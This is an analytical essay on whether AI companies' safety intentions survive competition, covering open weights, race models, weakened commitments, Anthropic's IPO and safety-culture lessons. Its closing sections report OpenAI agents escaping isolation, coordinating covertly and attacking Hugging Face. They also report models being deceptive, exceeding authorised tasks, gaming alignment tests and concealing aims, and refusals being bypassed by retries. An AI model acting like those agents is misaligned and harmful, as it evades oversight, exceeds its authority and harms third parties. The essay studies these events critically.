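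Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, lists more immediate benefits of openness in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it to their own needs, and the developer cannot change or withdraw their copy. Anthropic could not have secretly weakened a model running on a researcher's own computer. Openness also helps people whom companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

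The main objection is that publishing the weights can't be undone. The developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or repair the safeguards, and anyone with the skill can train the model not to refuse harmful requests. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times.

Dangerous abilities have already spread in this way. Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

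Defenders can use the same models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the previous version, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety researcher Papadatos considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both have a point about software, since one good patch can protect millions of computers but many organisations are slow to install it. Openness is much harder to defend for biology, because nobody can send out a patch that protects people from a new pathogen.

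Wide access also has mixed effects on the danger of coups. It stops a few insiders from being the only people with powerful AI, but if anyone can download an AI that can hack as well as an expert, a small group needs fewer accomplices to disrupt a government.

### How far behind the open models are

The further open models lag, the longer companies keep an ability to themselves and the more time defenders have to prepare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

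The gap is wider for hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but Barry and AISI used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily grown. Results depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they can see.

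A few months is a long time when models improve quickly. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released, such as the ones that found the weaknesses in cryptography. So open models limit how long a company can control access to an ability it already sells, but they do much less to limit what it can do in private.

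Published weights also don't benefit everyone equally. The best model that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla uses, while the best that fits on one server scored only ten points below. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models, and none came with a full account of its training data, so a buyer who suspects a model of a secret loyalty can inspect the weights but cannot trace where the loyalty came from.

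The research commons that Konwinski wants is narrower than "openness at all costs". Public and philanthropic money would help pay for it, though he accepts that this money could not match the companies' budgets. The commons would give more people the means to check the companies without handing every new ability to criminals. But it would need its own gatekeeper to decide which scientists to admit, and people outside it would want to know who had chosen that gatekeeper.

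### Limits on whoever holds the power

None of these proposals relies much on good motives. Hayek wanted a market that would function even with bad owners, Forethought wants rivals who can expose a plotter, and Konwinski thinks well of many lab leaders but still wants an alternative to depending on them. Pettit agrees that freedom should not depend on the character of the powerful, but he would disagree about the remedy. Being able to change suppliers gives people no share in controlling any supplier, and a published model gives them no control over a stranger who misuses it.

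ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026) argues that people who want to concentrate AI and people who want to distribute it both ask who should hold the power, when they should ask what rights everyone else has against the holder. It also raises doubts about licensing, quoting the economist George Stigler's 1971 claim that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". Stigler's claim is a good reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but courts would still need to enforce the rights the article proposes.

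Hayek wrote that power can be arbitrary even when it has a democratic origin, and that it must also have limits. He also thought competition needed a carefully designed legal framework. A market that restrains AI companies therefore depends on a state strong enough to break up a monopoly and stop a dangerous release, and on laws that keep that state from taking the companies' power for itself.

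## Do good intentions survive competition and money?

The case for careful builders depends on their staying careful even when a rival is about to overtake them. Critics think competition and money determine what a company does, whoever runs it. They can point to two simple models in which people with decent motives still cause a disaster.

### Several well-meaning actors

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who care only about the common good. Each can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous scientific discovery. Each estimates the step's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero, but every estimate contains a random error.

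Suppose the true value of the step is minus 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall between minus 2 and zero. A single actor goes ahead only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors whose errors are independent, all five hold back about 42% of the time (0.84 to the fifth power), so at least one goes ahead about 58% of the time. With ten actors, that rises to 82%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The harm happens because the most optimistic actor decides for all the others, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action.

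One of their examples is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. He was sincere throughout, and his reason for starting was much like Anthropic's. He was unusual in stopping when he no longer believed that reason.

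The five actors could counter the curse by taking a majority vote, which would cut the chance of going ahead with the harmful step from 58% to 3%. Without talking to each other, they could still cut it to 11% if each acted only when its estimate of the step's value was above 1. A good step worth 1 would still go ahead 97% of the time. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* stresses that actors who know they are fallible can make this kind of correction. But each has to treat its own enthusiasm as a sign that it may be wrong, which is hard for someone whose enthusiasm led them to found a company.

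A vote among the AI companies would also be skewed by who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to do something only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never developed the means. Someone who concluded ten years ago that nobody should build superhuman AI is unlikely to run a frontier lab today.

The model assumes that the step has the same value whoever takes it, but Amodei's case is that AI is safer when careful people build it. So the model applies better to publishing an AI system's weights, which has much the same effect whoever does it, than to whether Anthropic should exist. It also assumes that companies err independently, but the leading ones read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they tend to make the same mistakes, a vote among them would help less than the model predicts.

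The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a good plan. Suppose a pause in AI development would be worth plus 1 but needed the consent of five companies, each with a 16% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one refuses is again 58%, so five sincere companies would fail more often than not to agree on a pause that was good for everyone. A binding majority decision would help, but replacing the companies' leaders with better people would not.

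Some acts that most insiders would have opposed turned out well, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that they usually do. Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have voted against his leaking the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have voted for the leak. If the second reply is right, the people affected by a decision should have a vote on it, not just those able to carry it out.

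### A race between teams that fear disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilful team can win by taking fewer of them. The probability of disaster depends on the winner's precautions, ranging from zero if it took all of them to one if it took none.

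In the model, no team wants a disaster, which is as bad for the winner as for everyone else. But each team would rather win than see a rival win, and "enmity" is the strength of this preference. Each team reduces its precautions a little, the others respond, and they continue until no team gains by reducing them further.

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. Suppose teams' skill varies as much as their precautions can, and each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If everybody knows, it is 67% with two and 83% with five. Knowing every team's skill raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners to stay ahead. More teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than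 cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

In the model, if enmity is half as strong, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill take every precaution and the risk disappears. But careful builders believe it would be much worse if a careless team finished first. In the model, that belief counts as enmity, even if they dislike no one, and gives them a reason to cut corners.

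The model covers one race with one winner and leaves out the courts, customers and job candidates who might punish a careless team. Amodei's race to the top relies on these people. In the model, the dangerous information is about teams' skill. Embedded evaluators who published findings about a company's precautions would therefore not necessarily make the race worse, and might make rivals trust each other more.

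*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that something like this is already happening. Each company can slow its own work but not anyone else's, so companies acting in good faith move faster than any of them thinks wise. That fairly describes what the companies' leaders said in September 2026. To tell whether the companies cut corners as the model predicts, we have to look at what they have done.

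### Promises the companies weakened

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", meaning how to control AI much cleverer than people. It promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this work over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Although the four years had not run out, OpenAI in practice abandoned the promise when it disbanded the team.

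Anthropic made a stronger promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It would pause training if the danger from its models grew faster than its safety measures improved. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how this promise changed. In October 2024, a new version replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, then to 1.7 a year later. On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the commitment to pause with goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and outside review in some cases.

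Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone while competitors raced ahead would not have helped anyone. According to Time, the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan's argument is reasonable and may be right, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the promise. The difference was that keeping the promise now looked likely to become expensive.

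*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that each weakening came at a higher valuation, and that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month as the last weakening. This is weak evidence that money caused them, since almost everything Anthropic did in those years came at a higher valuation than what it did before.

### Restraint that cost something

Anthropic also held back a model it could have sold. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding security flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners, who used it to repair software. Amodei later disclosed that Anthropic had models of this class in February. It didn't release them to the public until June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. In an October post reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month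 model lead."

After an AI safety bill drafted by Anthropic leaked, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, with a post listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business but made AI safer. One was to make the company's biology safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft bill overrode so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. He also credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost, and considers it the best of the alternatives but still not good enough.

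OpenAI's clearest case came in September 2026, when Reuters reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety there, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but giving up a finished frontier model is expensive even for a month.

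Both companies also had commercial reasons for their decisions. Releasing Mythos early could have led to a wave of break-ins linked to Anthropic, and the limited release brought the company publicity and grateful partners. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the July incident. Still, companies usually have commercial reasons like these to take safety measures, and they often ignore them. The two cases show that safety staff or safety arguments could stop a release.

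In the same month that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it had a model that it would keep from the public until June. It was still cautious after it dropped the commitment, which may reassure someone who cares only about results. But people who depend on Anthropic's decisions have lost a standard they could hold the company to, and its good judgement can change without notice.

### Going public

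Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. The public stock offering was the largest ever, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei said that day that the pull between safety and progress was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

Anthropic's prospectus, the document describing the company to investors, had appeared in October. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages list risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports the company's warning that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports its warning that its ability to measure its models' alignment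 "may decline" because they had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims. Nolan also reports its warning that models did a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, quotes the prospectus as saying that Anthropic "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

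Lawyers write risk factors to protect a company from lawsuits by disappointed investors, so they include many things the company hopes will never happen. The line about verification is therefore not a statement of what Anthropic plans to do. But Anthropic could have told investors that it would withhold any model it could not verify, and accepted the effect on its share price. Instead, it kept the option of releasing one. Many journalists found the warnings extraordinary, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they played down the danger and made Anthropic look less willing to pay for safety than it is.

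Ordinary shareholders cannot vote Amodei out. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and a separate trust chooses most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. So the founders can say no if shareholders press for faster releases, fewer refusals or more automated research.

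Refusing could still be expensive. The prospectus describes about $750 billion in computing commitments, and Mills notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments even if customers leave. Missing certain payments could trigger defaults elsewhere. A company that chooses to slow down must still pay for computers it isn't fully using. These contracts may limit Anthropic's caution more than any shareholder can, and its founders signed them before the flotation.

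On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the plan in the prospectus is to have AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A month later, Amodei asked for a law to prevent the full version of that process. The two positions are compatible if the law binds everyone, since Anthropic would then lose no ground to rivals. Without such a law, investors have bought shares in a company that expects to do what its chief executive wants banned.

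Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. He was at least partly wrong. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced the delay to the next model's training. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. These decisions are the first sign of how Anthropic behaves as a listed company, and they count in its favour, though two weeks is too short for investors to have lost patience.

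### Those who left and those who stayed

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He also said that executives expressed fears in private that they softened in public.

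Colleagues who stayed agreed with much of this. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quote Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones.

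These warnings are good evidence that people inside Anthropic are sincerely afraid, but they come from three people who chose to speak, so they can't show what the rest think. Some critics dismiss such warnings as hype that raises the companies' valuations. That explanation fits Coxon badly, since he gave up his job, and Hubinger little better, since telling the public that your employer has no plan is unlikely to attract investors.

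Coxon and Hubinger disagree mainly about how much sincerity matters. Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in the year for its reputation on safety. *The State of AI* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Some former employees have described a similar strain from competing with OpenAI to Fortune. Coxon's criticism is the most damaging to Anthropic, but it does not allege bad faith, and it roughly matches the race model's prediction that a team that fears disaster will still cut corners. Hubinger could reply that the work would be in a worse state if everyone who was worried left.

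### Does power change the people who hold it?

Even without competitors, power itself might weaken good motives. Many psychologists have tested this by giving people a little power in a laboratory, or by asking them to remember a time when they had some. In a 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked people to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Of those who had just recalled having power, 33% drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of those who had recalled being powerless. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view.

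Results like this have not held up well. A large project called Many Labs 3 repeated an experiment from the same article with students at 20 universities and found almost no effect. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* retested a claim that feeling powerful makes people better at golf and darts. The original effects were large, at 0.71 and 0.73 standard deviations, but the new studies found little or no effect. That failure casts doubt on the method, which many studies of power and morality also use.

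*When those who know do share* tested whether power makes people keep important information from their group, which is closer to how a company might behave. In the first experiment, among people told simply to do the task, those with little power shared an average of 1.71 pieces of private information and those with more power shared 0.80. The correlation between having power and sharing less was 0.24, so power accounted for about 6% of the variation between people. In two further experiments the correlation fell to 0.14 and then to 0.09, the latter representing less than 1% of the variation. When participants had a shared group goal, power made little consistent difference. That is mildly encouraging for companies with a strong mission, though a group's goal may not be the public's.

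Studies of wealth have had similar trouble. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* followed up a claim that people of higher social class behave less ethically, and its last study found no overall effect of class. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, "power corrupts" is too simple because power can make people behave better or worse.

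In a more worrying experiment in 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let students acting as leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers. The leaders could take more for themselves by making the group as a whole poorer, and those with more followers and more freedom to choose did so more often. In a second study, people who had scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. These findings are relevant to AI founders, but they come from one team, and a student who runs a game for an hour is in a very different position from a chief executive with a board, a reputation and a decade of public promises. The psychology gives some reason to watch powerful people closely, but it is much too weak to support a prediction that Amodei or Altman will become worse.

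### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a company keeping a commitment that hurts its business while a rival pulls ahead. Outsiders learn much less from restraint by a company in the lead, because even one with weak motives can hold back without losing much. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think a company's motives are equally likely to be firm or weak. If a company with firm motives would keep a promise 95% of the time while leading, and one with weak motives 85%, seeing the promise kept raises your confidence that the motives are firm from 50% to only 53%. If they would keep it 90% and 30% of the time while falling behind, seeing it kept raises your confidence to 75%.

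Anthropic held back Mythos while it had a lead of several months. Its promise to pause applied whether or not it led, but it withdrew that promise before anyone could see whether the company would keep it. OpenAI's shelving of Astra is somewhat better evidence that good intentions survive competition, since Anthropic and Google were close competitors, but OpenAI had not committed in advance to any particular delay.

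Anthropic's January start date for pretraining and the 14-day wait it announced in November could test whether its good intentions survive competition. If OpenAI or Google released something clearly better in the meantime, keeping to both would be evidence against critics who expect competition to decide the matter, while finding a reason to start early would be evidence against Anthropic's defenders.

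By contrast, nobody can test Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, because he has not said what would convince him. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company make such a statement checkable by naming the person who can stop a project, the date from which that power applies and a number that outsiders can measure, and by showing that somebody has used or tested the stop. Even the simpler promises need some checking, because only people inside Anthropic can see when a training run begins.

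## How can outsiders judge a company's safety culture?

Besides keeping public promises, safety work consists largely of small decisions that outsiders never see, such as whether an engineer reports something odd in a log. Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice danger, report it and act on it even when that requires sacrifice. People who argue about AI companies often have little to go on except their impression of the leaders, so admirers cite Amodei's essays and critics cite his company's valuation. Older dangerous industries have had to find better evidence of safety culture.

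### What Chernobyl lacked

The term "safety culture" became common after a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded in April 1986. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency at first put most of the blame on the operators, who had broken rules during a test. In 1991 the group defined the term in a report, INSAG-4. Under its definition, an organisation has a safety culture if its structure and its people's attitudes ensure that safety problems get the attention "warranted by their significance" as "an overriding priority".

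A year later the group revised its account of the accident. Soviet engineers had discovered in 1983, at a Lithuanian plant with the same type of reactor, that lowering the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. The designers promised changes but had not made them by 1986. The operators at Chernobyl made serious mistakes, but they did not know what the shutdown button might do, although people far above them had known about the flaw for more than two years.

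James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, divided safety culture into four parts in 1997:

- In a reporting culture, staff tell others about their own errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, nobody punishes them for honest mistakes, though everyone knows that recklessness will have consequences.
- In a flexible culture, decisions pass in an emergency to whoever understands the problem best, regardless of rank.
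- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions and makes the changes, even large ones.

Staff who fear punishment stop reporting errors, so managers cannot learn from those errors. A rise in reported errors can therefore be good news, because it may mean that staff are less afraid to report them.

### Disasters without villains

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed safety rules when they decided to launch. She had begun her study believing that they had knowingly broken those rules to keep to the schedule.

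NASA's engineers first saw gas damage a rubber seal in a shuttle booster joint in 1981. The design allowed for no damage, but they studied the problem, decided the joint had a margin of safety, and flew again. Each time a damaged seal came back from a successful flight, it seemed to confirm that some damage was acceptable. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather would make the seals worse. They could not prove it with the data they had, and their own managers overruled them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this gradual shift in what people accept "the normalisation of deviance". In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after it had grown used to insulating foam hitting the craft during launch.

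Researchers disagree about whether better habits would be enough. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had few accidents for such dangerous work. These "high-reliability" theorists credited constant training, backup systems, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to defer to junior people who could see a problem.

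Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air force site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that was connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring error made the alarm sound the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway.

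No American nuclear weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, which high-reliability theorists can credit to good organisation. But Sagan found so many close calls that luck seems to have played a large part. Frontier AI has the kind of complexity that worried Perrow, since thousands of agents can act at once and affect each other in ways nobody planned. But a company can usually switch off an experiment without damaging anything, which is not true of a reactor or an aircraft in flight. The company therefore partly chooses how much time it has to catch a problem.

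In all of these accounts, disasters can happen without bad people. So a company with clearly decent and skilled staff may still be dangerous, and an accident is weak evidence that its leaders don't care.

### Four questions that critics run together

The claim that a company "isn't serious about safety" could mean that its leaders are insincere, its staff are not good enough at the work, the organisation ignores what its staff find, or nobody outside can check. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, and outsiders need different evidence to judge each.

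The best evidence that a company is sincere about safety is a choice that required it to give something up, along with private statements that match its public ones. Essays and safety papers are weaker evidence, because they also help a company recruit staff and reassure regulators. Even sacrifices are open to suspicion. When Amodei listed nine that Anthropic had made for Nathan Calvin, he acknowledged, according to Mowshowitz's summary, that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. A long record is harder to explain away than a single decision, because a hidden motive would have to account for all of it.

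Competence is easiest to judge from results that a company could have failed to achieve, such as correctly predicting what a new model will be able to do, finding its own failures before they harm anyone, or building safeguards that outsiders try and fail to break. Staff numbers are poor evidence, since a company can hire many excellent safety researchers and never consult them.

The time between a first warning and an effective response is a useful measure of whether a company acts on what it knows. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest also counting the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. They admire Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. A published safety framework is weaker evidence, because it describes what is supposed to happen after a warning.

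An outside check is useful evidence if the outsiders can choose what to examine, see the original material and publish an unwelcome conclusion. Announcing a partnership with a respected auditor proves little, because the contract may rule out all three. Outsiders may also be unable to check some claims yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because it learned in training how to pass them.

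### Companies that disclose more look worse

One company might have ten accidents, find eight and publish all eight, while another has forty, finds five and publishes two. Anyone judging them by published accidents would think the first was four times as dangerous, though it had a quarter as many accidents.

Anthropic's disclosures expose it to this sort of misreading. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers other lapses that the company described, including agents that ran unmonitored and unrestricted with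 access to sensitive resources. Critics could use all this against Anthropic because the company had disclosed it. Its competitors may have had similar lapses and either missed them or kept quiet.

A filter that fails for eleven months is evidence against a company's competence, even if the company reveals the failure itself. The disclosure is evidence that outsiders can check the company's work. Comparing Anthropic with a company that discloses less requires knowing what that company looked for and how hard it looked.

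### Grading from the outside and from the inside

The best-known comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), relies on what companies make public. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that they weighted as they saw fit. They read public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
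|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The ranking is more useful than the grades. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and some of the reviewers lead advocacy groups, so they may grade strictly, but they have no obvious reason to favour Anthropic over Mistral. A more serious limitation is that ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. Openness tends to bring a company worse news coverage but raises its score on the index, so a company could improve its grade by publishing more without becoming any safer. The reviewers knew that published documents can lack substance, and complained that even the leading companies'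 safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

The index's reviewers collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with many outside testers. By then, a team inside OpenAI had already seen agents misbehave in the tests that led to the company's worst accident, but the reviewers could not have known because nobody had published this.

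In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. The reviewers worked only from that internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but removed nothing.

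The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

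"Low risk" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The verdict may reflect the limits of current models rather than the strength of Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic is building more capable models. The review raises doubts about the company's competence, not its sincerity, since Anthropic gave METR the material that led to the criticism. Those doubts may apply to the whole field, because better methods may not exist. METR also reported in October that it had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own agents.

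### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

The accident at OpenAI happened during internal training and tests, including tests of how well AI agents could hack. OpenAI runs such tests to make its models safer, so, as with the alarm at Volk Field, a safety measure created a danger.

- In late May a team at OpenAI saw models under test reach the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An alert in June did not stop the evaluation.
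- In early July agents compromised an internal service and caused an outage, as OpenAI described in its technical report.
- From 8 July about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
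- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch about the attack without realising that the agents were its own. It made the connection on 20 July, according to the dates given by Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Nothing in this sequence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack or knew about it as it happened. Afterwards the company invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate on its premises. It asked them back twice, the second time to give them fuller records after they had pointed out what was missing. Cotra notes that OpenAI also reported slowing part of its training to improve safety. These are reasonable signs of good faith, though a company facing a public scandal would have had other reasons to cooperate.

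OpenAI looks worse on competence. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the 40 experts of the UN-mandated Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, identified the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel worried more that current training methods may lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. OpenAI partly agreed, concluding that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The Next Web adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

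OpenAI does worst on whether it acted on what it knew. About six weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals the company missed or did not act on. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI also once wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. In Reason's terms, some people reported what they saw but the organisation did not learn from it. Normalisation of deviance may have played a part, because strange behaviour is easy to dismiss in a test that asks agents to hack.

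The June alert was harder to judge at the time than it looks now that everybody knows what followed, because a company that runs tens of thousands of agents must get many alerts that lead nowhere. To judge the staff fairly, outsiders would want to know how many similar alerts they received that month and what they did about the others.

Outsiders could check only part of this. OpenAI set the period that METR and Redwood would examine, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. So they studied in detail what the agents did, but not why the people in charge missed the warnings. The review *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for leaving out its employees' reasoning too. METR later called for investigations that would also trace the causes of an incident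 and test whether the developer's remedies would work. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

METR also disclosed that it was aware a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. Even honest investigators face this temptation to soften their findings if they depend on invitations.

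### What Anthropic found when it looked

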